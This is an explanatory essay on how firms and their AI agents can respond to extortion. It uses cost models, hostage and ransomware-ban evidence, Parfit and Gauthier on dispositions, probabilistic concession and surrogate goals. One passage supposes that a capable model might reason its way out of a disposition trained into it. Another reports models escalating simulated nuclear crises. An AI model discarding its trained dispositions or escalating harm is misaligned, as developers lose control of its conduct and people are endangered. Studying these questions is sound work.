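If refusal deters everyone who can be deterred, it loses less than conceding only while Nu, the number of threateners who cannot be deterred, is below about 2.2. Even when every threatener can be deterred, refusal may be no better than conceding. If it deters only 90% of the 20 threats, the two remaining attacks do as much harm as conceding to all 20 demands.

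In general, refusing is cheaper only if the number of threats that still arrive is less than D/H of the number a paying firm would receive. For the mail-order firm, refusal has to eliminate more than 90% of threats. With one undeterred threat, it has to deter at least 94.5% of the others. (The same ratio sets how accurately a threatener must predict an updateless agent before refusing becomes that agent's better policy.)

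### When payment fails or the threat is empty

Payment doesn't always prevent the harm. If one payment in ten is followed by an attack anyway, each threat costs a paying firm 20 on average, and refusal stays cheaper with up to five undeterred threats instead of two.

The competitor that profits from the outage is especially likely to attack even after the firm has paid, because attacking would still earn it 3. If it attacks either way, paying costs the firm 110 and refusing costs 100. Although a threatener like this can't be deterred, the firm has no reason to pay it and should leave it out of Nu. Rigid refusal loses most against threateners who would have kept their word, such as an extortionist whose script stops when the money arrives.

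A payment can also fail even if the threatener means to honour the deal. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) describes the case of Pierre Korkie, a South African hostage in Yemen. Someone had paid $200,000 for his release, but he died in an American rescue attempt hours before his captors were due to free him.

Many threats are bluffs, which also favours refusal. If only half of refused threats lead to an attack, the limit on Nu again rises to five. If fewer than one in ten do, refusing is cheaper than conceding even if it deters nobody. Most mass-mailed threats probably fall into this last group, because sending a message is much cheaper than attacking a website. But a threatener whose software has already copied a firm's files can publish them for almost nothing, so it has little reason to back down.

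Paying may also attract more threats. In the 1790s, Barbary pirates captured American ships, and Congress sent $1 million to free them and their crews. War on the Rocks reports that a second group of pirates then demanded payment too, and that pirates took another 700 Americans over the next twenty years. If paying raised the number of deterrable threats in the mail-order case from 20 to 35, the limit on Nu would rise from 2.2 to 3.9. That 75% increase in threats is about the middle of the range Brandt and colleagues estimated for kidnappings.

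Demands can grow too. When Argentina's government refused to make concessions in the 1970s, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead. Jenkins reports that ransom demands there soon rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. If paying tripled the average demand on the mail-order firm from 10 to 30, refusing would still cost less than paying if up to eight threats were undeterred. The Argentine case also shows that refusal can divert threats to someone else. The firm counts a diverted threat as deterred, even though another firm then faces it.

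If we combine these corrections, so that one payment in ten fails, half of refused threats are bluffs and paying attracts 75% more deterrable threats, the mail-order firm does better by refusing even when it faces as many as 23 undeterred threats. So the simple comparison is probably too favourable to paying, provided that refusal deters most of the other threats.

A firm that always refuses can seldom find out whether refusing deters threats, because it sees the threats that still arrive but not those it has prevented. Even the United States has little evidence. The kidnappings that Jenkins counted average about eight a year, which is too few to show clearly what the policy achieved.

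### What refusal has cost hostages

The harm from refusal is easier to measure than the benefits. The American and British governments refuse to pay ransoms, while several continental European governments are known to pay. New America collected the cases of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Of the American hostages, 43% died, were still captive or remained unaccounted for, compared with 19% of all Westerners. The gap was wider among hostages of jihadist groups, which freed 25% of Americans, 33% of Britons and 81% of hostages from the rest of the European Union.

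Even captors who wanted publicity often let hostages go. ISIS murdered three of its four American hostages in Syria, and the fourth died in captivity, but it released 14 of 16 continental Europeans. Refusing to pay hadn't deterred the kidnappers from taking the Americans, and a ransom might well have saved them.

Among the jihadists' hostages, 75% of Americans never went free, compared with 19% of continental Europeans. At those rates, refusal would have to prevent roughly three quarters of kidnappings to leave no more people dead or captive than paying does. If concessions encourage 64% to 87% more kidnappings, as Brandt and colleagues estimate, refusal prevents only 39% to 47%.

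This comparison probably overstates the case for paying. Kidnappers may treat Americans worse for other reasons, and New America attributes part of the gap to the United States' prominent role in the world. The calculation also leaves out any harm terrorists do with the ransom money. Even so, the comparison suggests that a policy can deter many threats but still far fewer than the calculation requires.

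New America doubts that refusal deters kidnappers at all, because it found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. The United States had the most hostages, 225, compared with 143 for France and 137 for Britain. But these totals also depend on how many citizens a country has in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues used a better method for detecting deterrence, looking at how kidnappings changed over time in groups of countries that made concessions more or less often. They found similar effects over the longer period from 1978 to 2013.

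A country that starts refusing ransoms may lose more hostages before its refusal deters kidnappers. In 2010 France resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French hostage deaths in New America's database came after the failed rescue that marked this change. But France still paid sometimes, including to ISIS in 2014, so kidnappers still had reason to take French hostages.

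### Parfit and Gauthier on the coconut

Even if refusing is the better policy on average, an agent may face a threat where it knows that refusal will be disastrous. Parfit gives the example of an islander who, to escape slavery, made himself ignore all threats, and later died because he wouldn't give up a coconut. Parfit used the case against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that if having a disposition is in your interests, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier wanted to use this principle to show that it is rational to keep promises, even when you would gain more by breaking them.

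Parfit examined three ways of stating Gauthier's view.

1. *It is rational to act on a disposition if you acquired it because you reasonably expected it to make your life go better.* The islander should then refuse and die. Gauthier at first accepted this.
2. *It is rational only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made your life go better.* Gauthier moved to this view, which lets the islander hand over the coconut, because his disposition is about to kill him. But suppose it had also saved his life years earlier. Its past benefits might then outweigh the cost of dying now, and he should refuse after all. Parfit saw no reason to die for a disposition merely because it was once useful.
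3. *It is rational only if having the disposition is making your life go better now.* The islander can then give in. But someone who can secretly break a promise would be better off, at that moment, without the disposition to keep it, so Gauthier would lose his defence of promise-keeping.

An AI agent that asked, when threatened, whether its refusal policy was still beneficial would concede whenever it expected refusal to lead to an attack. A threatener could foresee this, so the policy would protect the agent no better than having none. An agent that considered only its original reasons for adopting the policy would refuse no matter how much harm followed.

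Gauthier later looked for something in between. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) asked when it is rational to honour an assurance, then turned to threats and withdrew part of Gauthier's earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. Carrying out a single failed threat is normally irrational, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if it had never made the threat. But it can be rational as part of a policy. A company that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices, for example, may lose money on one occasion but gain overall. Gauthier excluded "apocalyptic" threats, which, if carried out, would lose the threatener more than the whole policy could ever gain.

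Gauthier also suggested that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to threateners, and the same accounting applies to that policy. If refusal saves the mail-order firm $200,000 in payments, the firm still comes out ahead after an outage that costs $100,000, but not after one that costs $10 million. But a threatener who knew these figures would threaten slightly more than $200,000 in harm.

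Another detail of Parfit's story suggests a different exception. A rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. He no longer needs to deter future threats, which was the reason for his disposition. Similarly, a firm that will close next week has little to gain from its reputation for refusing. But if its agent pays in the last week, threateners will wait for that week, and by the reasoning of Selten's chain-store game, the policy may then fail in earlier weeks too.

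A developer who chooses an agent's disposition in advance doesn't need to settle the dispute between Parfit and Gauthier, but the dispute matters if the agent can think about its own disposition. Gauthier argued that people can't sincerely intend to retaliate if they believe retaliating would be irrational. Parfit replied that they sometimes can, though they might need drugs or hypnosis.

Training can give an AI model a disposition to refuse without convincing it that refusal is rational, but a capable model that considers refusal irrational might reason its way out of the disposition. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that a disposition carries over better when training includes the reasons for it. If Parfit is right, developers should be careful which reasons they give. They can truthfully tell a model that refusing makes it a less attractive target. But the claim that refusing is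 still the best thing to do once the threat has been made may be false in the islander's case, even if it would be useful for the model to believe it.

### An exception for catastrophes

The larger the harm, the less often deterrence can fail before refusing becomes worse than paying. Suppose an attack would cost the firm 10 million dollars and threateners still demand only 10 thousand. Twenty payments a year come to 200 thousand, so one attack costs as much as fifty years of paying. Even if refusal deters all twenty of these threats, it is the worse policy if the chance of one undeterred threat each year is more than about 2%.

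A threatener that could do so much damage would probably ask for more. If it demanded 1 million dollars, H would be ten times D, as in the original case. But averages understate the danger if the attack would bankrupt the firm, because a bankrupt firm can't benefit from a reputation that deters later threats.

It therefore seems sensible to let an agent concede when refusal would be catastrophic, but this exception might make a disposition to ignore threats less valuable in the first place. Gauthier made this point before Parfit considered a similar objection, that the islander should have become someone who ignores threats except when doing so would be disastrous. That exception would have kept the islander in slavery.

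A firm that has its agent make an exception for catastrophes could give someone who would have threatened a brief outage, or nothing at all, a reason to prepare a catastrophe. Suppose a threatener demands $1 million and threatens to do $10 million of harm. The threat costs $50,000 to make and another $500,000 to carry out if the agent refuses. If the agent concedes to 1% of threats, whatever their size, the threatener loses $535,000 on average. If the agent concedes to 90% of catastrophic threats, the threatener gains $800,000 on average.

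An exception for the largest threats also rewards exaggeration. A threatener that can cause only a brief outage may claim that it can destroy every backup, so the agent would have to demand evidence, which the threatener could provide by destroying one backup. *Factors of extortion scenarios* also describes "threat auctions", in which several extortionists make increasingly large threats against the same target to outbid one another. The target can't satisfy all of them, so some are likely to carry out their threats. According to the essay, such auctions probably wouldn't work well, because a target that receives many threats has more reason to refuse them all. A known exception for the largest threats would weaken that reason.

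Current models don't necessarily back down when a threat is enormous. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had leading models, including Claude and GPT-5.2, play opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. After 268 nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time, and 18% of the time once the actions reached the level of tactical nuclear weapons. They more often escalated in return. When opponents did back down, they were facing models that had already shown they would follow through. These were war games rather than ransom demands, but the results suggest that refusing catastrophic threats can be dangerous, since a threatener whose threats fail may carry one out to make the next one credible. Predictable restraint was also risky, because opponents escalated against GPT-5.2 when they trusted it not to respond aggressively.

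Whether to make an exception for catastrophic threats depends on how many extra ones it would attract. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an undeterred threat to cause 10 million dollars of harm, and that paying would avert it. Always refusing then costs 100,000 dollars a year on average. If the demand is 100,000 dollars, the exception is cheaper as long as it attracts less than about one extra threat a year. If the demand is 1 million dollars, the limit falls to about one extra threat every eleven years. A threatener that knows about the exception will demand as much as it can get, so it is safer to plan for the stricter limit.

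## Ransomware payment bans as refusal enforced by an institution

A government can stop firms from free-riding on each other's refusals by making it illegal for a whole class of targets to pay. North Carolina and Florida have banned public bodies from paying ransomware gangs, and the UK plans a similar ban. These laws bind people, but ransomware is probably the closest existing parallel to the extortion that AI agents may face, because the attackers work from a distance, automate part of the job and move from one victim to the next.

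The Home Office's *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025) describes the most common ransomware business model, in which one group writes the software and lets other criminals use it for a share of each ransom. The attackers therefore don't need advanced skills. They encrypt the victim's files, steal copies, or both, and demand cryptocurrency for restoring the files or keeping the copies private. Most attackers work from Russia and other countries that don't routinely cooperate with British police. By industry estimates, ransomware criminals took in more than $1 billion in 2023.

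In the mail-order case, the extortionist spends $4,000 on the attack only if the firm refuses. An attacker that encrypts files has already done the damage when it makes its demand, and withholding the key costs it nothing. If it spends the whole $5,000 in advance and demands $10,000, it loses money whenever p, the chance of payment, is below 50%. It can't save money by bluffing, so it is easier to deter than a bluffer, who loses money only when p is below 10%. But the victim has more reason to pay, because its files will stay locked if it refuses, whereas a threatened outage may never happen.

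### The UK's plan

In January 2025 the Home Office asked for views on three measures.

1. A ban on ransom payments by all public bodies, including local councils, and by regulated operators of critical infrastructure such as power and transport. Central government departments already couldn't pay.
2. A "payment prevention regime" for everyone else. Victims would have to tell the government that they intended to pay, and officials would review the payment. They could block it if the money might go to terrorists or to criminals under sanctions. Otherwise the victim would decide.
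3. A duty to report attacks within 72 hours, with a fuller report within 28 days.

The reasoning behind the ban closely resembles Schelling's. The Home Office argued that criminals weigh the ransom they can charge against the chance that the victim will pay. It therefore wanted non-payment to be a "public and binding commitment" that attackers would know about.

The Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (July 2025) reports that 72% of survey respondents supported the ban and 23% opposed it. Among respondents who worked in the public sector or critical infrastructure, 79% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, compared with 54% of other respondents. These are the opinions of people who chose to reply, so they are weak evidence of what attackers will do. Respondents were split on a payment prevention regime for everyone outside the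 ban, with 47% in favour and 44% against. The government decided to continue developing all three measures.

The plan's future was uncertain over the next year. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised "national security exemptions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Ransomware Payment Ban to Come with Exemptions, Security Minster Say*. In June 2026 a Computer Weekly opinion piece, *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, pointed out that the government had left the ban out of the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws.

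On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with the measures, which will form part of a National Security Bill (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban still covers public bodies and critical infrastructure, but only medium and large organisations will have to report attacks. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover demands over stolen data, and that organisations that break it will face fines.

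The government seems to have dropped the payment prevention regime. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, points out that neither the announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament mentioned it. Organisations outside the ban will instead have to notify the government within 24 hours of paying, when officials can no longer stop the payment. CircleID's *UK Proposes Ransomware Payment Ban for Public Services and Critical Infrastructure* confirmed on 4 December that none of the new requirements was yet in force.

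### Bans in two American states, and reporting in Australia

North Carolina was the first American state to ban public bodies from paying ransoms, according to Hunton's *North Carolina becomes first state to prohibit public entities from paying ransoms*. Its ban covers the whole public sector, including the courts, schools and the state university, StateScoop reports. Florida's ban took effect on 1 July 2022. It applies to state agencies, counties and municipalities, which must also report attacks within 12 hours, according to Hunton's *Florida enacts law prohibiting state agencies from paying cyber ransoms*.

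North Carolina also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attackers. In The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*, the state's chief risk officer, Rob Main, says the law takes the decision about paying "off the table". But the law firm Connell Foley warns that a victim that never intends to pay may still need to talk to the attackers to find out what they did and gain time to strengthen its defences.

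The North Carolina law, as quoted in *Why The North Carolina Ransomware Law Won't Help*, applies to attackers who encrypt data and then offer to decrypt it for a ransom. An attacker who only copies files and threatens to publish them doesn't fit this description, and CPO Magazine considers it unclear whether the ban covers such cases.

Australia requires organisations to report ransom payments but doesn't ban them in general. According to Westminster Brief, a British MP told Parliament that the scheme had been successful so far, but the MP was arguing for a similar law, not reporting a measurement. A reporting duty probably does little to lower p by itself, though some victims may prefer not to pay if they have to tell the government.

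| | Who may not pay | Who must report, and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Public bodies and critical infrastructure | Medium and large organisations, within 72 hours of discovering an attack; payers outside the ban, within 24 hours of paying | Planned |
| North Carolina | All public bodies, including schools | Public bodies, within 24 hours of an attack | In force |
| Florida | State agencies, counties and municipalities | The same bodies, within 12 hours of an attack | In force |
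| Australia | No general ban | Organisations that pay | In force |

### Why the figures can't settle whether bans work

Good evidence on whether the state bans reduced attacks is hard to find. Comparing the number of recorded attacks before and after each ban would be misleading because both states also made public bodies report attacks, which raises the number on record. For example, if attacks fell from 40 a year to 30 while the share reported rose from half to all, the official count would rise from 20 to 30. Florida's law also set new security standards for local government, which could reduce attacks even if the ban had no effect.

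A better test would compare public universities in North Carolina, which can't pay ransoms, with those in Florida, which can, because a national trend would affect both. But if North Carolina's ban drove attackers to Florida's universities, the comparison would show a large benefit even though the total number of attacks hadn't changed.

The share of victims who pay is also uncertain. A minister said in an April 2026 parliamentary answer, included in Parallel Parliament's *Cybercrime and Cybersecurity* (2026), that there was no single authoritative estimate because so many victims don't report attacks. Recent industry reports suggest that the share is already falling, so a further fall after the UK's ban begins may not be due to the ban.

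Surveys of ransomware victims can disagree widely about how many pay. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) cites an IBM survey in which 70% of executives whose organisations had been attacked said they had paid. In another survey from about the same time, 96% of victims said they had not. The British government's survey found that in 2024, 48% of businesses had a policy of not paying, and the minister gave a more recent figure of 52%. Neither figure shows how many businesses would keep to that policy if their files were locked.

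Sanctions provide some evidence about a different kind of ban, on paying a particular gang. In 2019 the United States imposed sanctions on the leader and several members of Evil Corp, a group based in Moscow that had extorted at least $300 million. According to the Home Office, this made it harder for the gang to get victims to pay. But some members switched from mass attacks to targeting high-earning organisations, and others began using software from other gangs, which probably made it harder for victims to tell whom they were paying. The United States indicted the gang's leaders at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the disruption came from the ban on payments.

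### Backups, stolen data and the attacker's choice of target

Laszka and colleagues modelled ransomware as a game between one attacker and two groups of organisations, such as hospitals and universities. Each organisation decides how much effort to put into backing up its data. The attacker decides how much effort to put into attacking each group and what ransom to demand. Organisations that suffer an attack then decide whether to pay.

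A victim pays only if the ransom is no higher than the value of the data it would otherwise lose for good. An organisation that backs up its data twice as often loses half as much, so the most the attacker can charge also falls by half. Suppose it costs an attacker $3 million to infect 100 organisations. If each would lose data worth $50,000, the attacker can collect up to $5 million. If they all back up twice as often, the attacker can collect at most $2.5 million and would lose money by attacking, so the organisations have deterred the attack without committing themselves to refuse.

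The model doesn't include a payment ban, but we can add one by assuming that the hospitals never pay. The attacker then spends all its effort on the universities, if attacking them is profitable. The hospitals also have more reason to make backups, because they can no longer buy their data back. In the model, a ban doubles how often an organisation backs up if it had planned to pay and expects ransomware to destroy three times as much data as ordinary failures.

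Backups don't help against a threat to publish or sell stolen data. Li and Liao (2021) found in another game-theoretic model that neither backups nor a policy of never paying works once attackers can sell what they steal. On the mail-order figures, an attacker that spends $5,000 and can sell the customer list for $6,000 makes a profit even if nobody pays a ransom. The option to sell data doesn't always increase attackers' profits, though, because victims may be less willing to pay someone who might sell the data anyway. Victims have good reason to worry about this, because when police took over the systems of LockBit, then the most prolific ransomware group, they found data from victims who had paid.

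*To pay or not*, by Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, adapts earlier models of kidnapping to ransomware, treating the victim's files as the hostage. Most of those models dealt with political or terrorist hostage-taking. Ransomware gangs mainly want money, so a payment ban should deter them better than it deters terrorists who also want publicity. However, ransomware negotiators told TechRepublic (*UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward*) that some attackers want to steal data or cause disruption for political reasons, and that others might respond to a ban with more aggressive threats.

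### Attackers who hit whoever they can

Many security professionals doubt that attackers will take notice of a British ban. Zorz describes a workshop that the defence think tank RUSI held in early 2025 with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some thought the ban was unlikely to reduce attacks much, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't target the UK in particular. They also noted that British victims probably make up less than a tenth of the world's total.

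Suppose 5% of victims are British, the ban covers a fifth of those, and 30% of all victims pay. If the ban stopped every payment it applied to, the worldwide payment rate would fall from 30% to 29.7%, a change that an attacker who chooses victims at random would hardly notice.

But attackers may still be able to choose their victims after breaking in. Suppose it costs $1,000 to get into a network and another $4,000 to find, copy and lock the important files. Once inside, an attacker who plans to demand $10,000 should continue only if p, the chance of being paid, is above 40%. An attacker who finds that the victim is a hospital that can't legally pay may leave. The ban could therefore prevent much of the damage even if it prevents no break-ins. Evil Corp's move to high-earning organisations suggests that at least some gangs choose their victims by what they can pay.

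The ban can deter attackers only if they recognise that it applies to their victim. A hospital or council is easy to identify, but the government will not publish a full list of the critical infrastructure operators the ban covers. Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a government spokesperson did not respond.

Keeping the list secret could help or harm the operators on it. Suppose an attacker has broken into a company that might be on the list, and companies outside the ban pay 60% of the time. If the attacker thinks 40% of such companies are on the list and never pay, it puts p, the chance of payment, at 36% and leaves. The ban then also protects companies it doesn't cover. If the attacker thinks only 20% are on the list, it puts p at 48% and continues the attack, which harms even the companies that can't pay.

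### Secret payments and easier targets

An organisation banned from paying can still pay in secret. Some respondents told the Home Office that penalties would lead victims to hide incidents, and others worried that companies might pay through entities outside the UK. The attacker could then threaten to reveal the illegal payment unless the organisation pays a second ransom.

A fine has to be large to prevent secret payments. On the mail-order figures, a victim that is certain to suffer the attack's full damage saves $90,000 by paying. If the authorities discover one secret payment in five, the fine has to exceed $450,000 to make refusing cheaper. Respondents were uneasy about imposing such penalties on organisations that were already victims. Criminal penalties for managers might deter payment at lower cost to the organisation, because the person who approves the payment would bear the risk.

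The businesses that help victims pay may be easier to control than the victims. Banks, insurers and ransom brokers deal with many cases, and a broker that arranged illegal payments would risk its whole business. Insurance can both encourage and discourage payment, according to *How Cyber Insurance Influences the Ransomware Payment Decision*, which draws on interviews with 65 professionals.

Attackers may also move to organisations that are still allowed to pay. Half of the Home Office's respondents wanted a wider ban, including a quarter who wanted one for the whole economy. They also warned against setting thresholds for the payment prevention regime, because criminals could demand sums just below a threshold or attack firms too small to be covered. Small firms often can't afford ransomware insurance or specialists to restore their systems. The government has responded with £90 million to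 help small and medium-sized businesses, which may make them harder to attack but does nothing to stop them paying.

The government's stated aim is to make critical sectors less attractive targets, so the ban could succeed even if it displaces attacks onto other sectors. If a gang attacks a furniture shop instead of a hospital, the total harm probably falls, though the shop is worse off. A ban that covered the whole economy would prevent this displacement within the UK, but gangs could still attack firms abroad.

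### Hospitals that stay offline

The most serious objection to the ban is that it could keep an essential service down when a payment would have restored it. In June 2024 ransomware disabled the systems of Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for several London hospitals. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience* (2025) records a ministerial statement that the attack delayed more than 11,000 appointments and contributed to a patient's death. This does not show how much of the harm a payment would have prevented. Even after a payment, the attackers would still have had to supply a working key, and the hospitals would have had to restore their systems safely.

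Survey respondents were almost evenly split on exceptions to a ban, with 43% in favour and 40% against. Supporters mostly had in mind threats to life, national security and critical services. But a known exception for hospitals would give attackers a reason to target them.

The government would do better to make refusal less damaging before it forbids payment. Hospitals with recent backups, spare laboratory capacity and specialists on call can hold out longer. In the survey, 79% thought help with managing an attack would improve compliance with the ban, and fewer thought guidance would. A hospital facing two months without its systems may decide to pay secretly and risk a fine, but it has little reason to do so if it can restore them in two days.

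### Building the ban into payment systems

A legal ban punishes people after they pay, whereas a payment system could stop the payment. The payment prevention regime came fairly close to this. The Home Office intended to give victims who followed the procedure proof they could show to any ransom broker. Banks had also asked whether they would be liable for processing illegal payments. A payment company could go further by checking the proof automatically.

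1. An organisation's AI agent asks to pay $10,000 to an account it has never paid before.
2. The payment company looks up whether the organisation is on the government's list of those that may not pay ransoms.
3. If it is, the company releases the money only if the payee is on a register of approved suppliers.
4. If it isn't, but the payee deals in cryptocurrency, the company asks for a signed proof that officials have reviewed the payment, and rejects the payment without one.

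If the law required payment companies to block ransom payments, the block would hold even if a firm's manager wanted to pay, unlike a spending limit that the firm sets for itself. It would also work on an AI agent, even though the agent doesn't fear fines. The block would stop a payment whether or not anyone later discovered the attempt, so fines would be needed only for payments made by other routes.

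The government could enforce the ban with a secret list shared only with payment companies, although attackers might discover who was on it by making demands and seeing which payments failed. If the aim is deterrence, the government would do better to let attackers check whether a target is on the list before they strike, at least for organisations whose public role is already obvious.

The software would mainly struggle to recognise a ransom. The law can forbid ransoms in general and let a court decide later whether a particular payment was one, but software has to decide at once from the payee, the amount and any accompanying documents. It could approve a ransom disguised as an invoice from a registered consultant, yet it would block an urgent order for medical supplies from a new company. The gap in North Carolina's law shows that a literal rule can miss a slightly different form of extortion.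 A judge might interpret the law broadly enough to cover stolen data, but a program that checks for encrypted files would allow the payment.

Some of the Home Office's respondents wanted officials to consider all the circumstances before imposing a penalty. A payment system that enforced the ban without discretion would treat a hospital trying to restore intensive care the same as a council trying to avoid embarrassment. If officials could approve exceptions, they could treat the two differently, but the attacker could then try to persuade those officials too.

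Like a spending limit, a payment rule doesn't stop an agent from handing over data or access, or agreeing to stay silent. North Carolina's ban on communicating with attackers would prevent some bargaining over such concessions, and a firm could enforce a similar rule by blocking its agent's replies to known extortionists. But the agent couldn't ask them which files they had taken, and it might not recognise them if they wrote from a new address.

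The law and the payment system would also cover different payments. A law can cover every account that a British hospital holds, including accounts that its AI agent can't use, but it is harder to enforce against a foreign company that pays on the hospital's behalf. A rule in a payment network can apply in many countries, but only to payments through that network. Neither would stop a hospital's supplier in another country from buying cryptocurrency outside the network and paying the ransom itself.

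## Policies between paying and flat refusal

An agent can give in to some threats and still make threats unprofitable. In the mail-order case, if threateners carry out their threats, the agent could pay one time in three without making the firm worth threatening. The firm would then suffer a third fewer outages from threateners who can't be deterred.

### Conceding just rarely enough

Yudkowsky described a rule of this kind in a work of fiction, using a bargaining game. One player proposes how to split 10 dollars, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Suppose the second player thinks 5 each would be fair but is offered 4. According to *Probabilistic Negotiation*, which restates the rule, the second player should accept with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps 6 if the offer is accepted, so on average it earns the proposer just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, slightly less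 than a fair offer would. An offer of 1 would leave the proposer 9, so the second player should accept it just under 5/9 of the time.

A player who rejects all unfair offers gets nothing from an offer of 4, while one who follows this rule gets about 3.3 on average. The rule also does less damage when the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, because they still reach a deal five times out of six. Kokotajlo's two AIs, which went to war over different formulas for a fair split, might usually have reached a deal under this rule.

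The same reasoning applies to threats, except that the threatener should expect slightly less than it would have had without the threat. The agent should therefore concede with a probability just under (K + m)/(D + K), by the condition for an unprofitable threat. The results below assume K = 4, m = 1 and an attack after every refusal.

| Demand (thousands of dollars) | Concede less often than | Firm's average loss per threat (thousands) |
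|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/6, or 83% | 18 |
| 10 | 5/14, or 36% | 68 |
| 50 | 5/54, or 9% | 95 |

Flat refusal would cost the firm 100 thousand in each case. The rule therefore saves a lot when the demand is small, but hardly anything when it is large. If the demand is 10 thousand and the policy deters 20 other threats, paying everyone becomes cheaper than the rule at about 3.5 undeterred threats, compared with about 2.2 for flat refusal.

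The rule also lets the agent concede more often when the threat is expensive to carry out. If the attack would cost the threatener 200 thousand, the agent could pay 95% of the time and the threatener would still lose money on average. This might suit two countries that could ruin each other, but software makes attacks on firms cheap.

### What the agent has to know

To apply the rule, the agent needs to know what the threat costs the threatener and whether the threatener is bluffing. Against a bluffer, the limits fall to 10% for a demand of 10 thousand and 2% for a demand of 50 thousand. An agent that can't tell should use these lower limits, which make its policy almost the same as flat refusal. If it knows nothing about the threatener's costs, it should simply refuse.

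The threatener can also exploit the rule by exaggerating how much an attack would cost it. If it persuades the agent that the cost is 40,000 dollars instead of 4,000, the agent will think it can safely concede up to 82% of the time. If the agent then concedes 80% of the time, the threatener makes an average profit of 6,200 dollars per threat.

A policy of sometimes accepting unfair offers is also vulnerable to repeated offers. Suppose the proposer in the 10-dollar game can try again after each rejection, and the other player judges every offer separately. The proposer offers 1 dollar, then 2, and so on until the other player accepts, which is certain at 5. On average, the proposer ends up with about 8.3 dollars and the other player with 1.7. Similarly, if an agent has a 35% chance of paying each time it receives a demand, an extortionist who sends the same demand up to five times has an 88%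 chance of getting the money.

The agent could instead make one random choice for each threat and stick to it, but the extortionist might write again under another name. Sticking to the first choice also causes problems in ordinary bargaining. If a supplier returns with a better offer because another buyer has dropped out, an agent that ignores all second offers will lose the deal.

Threateners also need to know how often the agent concedes. A single payment disproves a claim of flat refusal, but an outsider would need to see dozens of responses to tell an agent that pays 35% of the time from one that pays 50%. A threatener who hears of one payment may conclude that the agent gives in easily, even if the agent was following the rule. The firm could publish the rule and have ordinary code draw the random number, but it would still have to show that the agent obeys the result.

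### Giving threateners a harmless target

Another approach leaves the agent's concessions unchanged and makes failed threats harmless. A surrogate goal is an extra goal given to an agent so that threateners target it instead of something the principal cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 essay.

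Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of Alice, who wants to avoid death threats and so adopts a strong aversion to platinum spheres exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can now demand money by threatening to make such a sphere. Alice takes this as seriously as a threat to her life and may well pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

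The mail-order firm could have its agent treat a threat by someone to burn 4 thousand dollars of their own money as seriously as a threat to cause an outage. Suppose the agent concedes to either threat 30% of the time. The threatener does equally well with both, since burning the money costs as much as the attack. But if the threat is to burn money, the firm's average loss falls from 73 thousand dollars to 3 thousand, because the burning does the firm no harm.

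If both threats cost the same, the threatener has no reason to prefer the harmless one. DiGiovanni suggests making the harmless threat slightly cheaper. For example, the agent might respond to the burning of $3,900 as it would to an attack costing $4,000. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that a developer could instead make the agent less likely to concede to the original threat. That would be riskier if a threatener didn't know about the surrogate goal, because the agent would then refuse more threats that could hurt the firm.

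An agent with a surrogate goal has to concede to threats to burn money as readily as it used to concede to threats of outages. If it ignored the new threats, threateners would go back to threatening outages, and if it conceded more readily, the firm would attract more extortion. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to leave threats as attractive as before. A strong commitment to refuse makes threats less attractive, which may give threateners a reason to punish agents that adopt one. A surrogate goal gives them no such reason, but it also doesn't reduce the ransoms the firm pays.

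### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises surrogate goals to cases where several parties let representatives act for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every party at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played the original game. The parties can adopt one without predicting who would have won or agreeing on what is fair.

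In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. Under the original instructions, the countries raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Under the new instructions, neither country raises an army, but the commissions must treat a clash of demands as if it meant war. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

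| Who demands the desert | Original game | New game, as the commissions must value it | New game, as it affects the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs in both games, so they should make the same choices. Where they would have started a war, they now make conflicting demands without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Each country's new instructions must also apply only if the other country adopts them. Otherwise, one country could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

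Safe Pareto improvements don't exist in every game, but new methods make them available more often. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld let players choose between meaningless tokens and commit in advance to what they will do for each combination of tokens. They then let players also commit to destroying money, paying each other, or trading with an outsider who bets on the result. In randomly generated games, these added commitments, especially payments between players, made improvements more frequent and larger.

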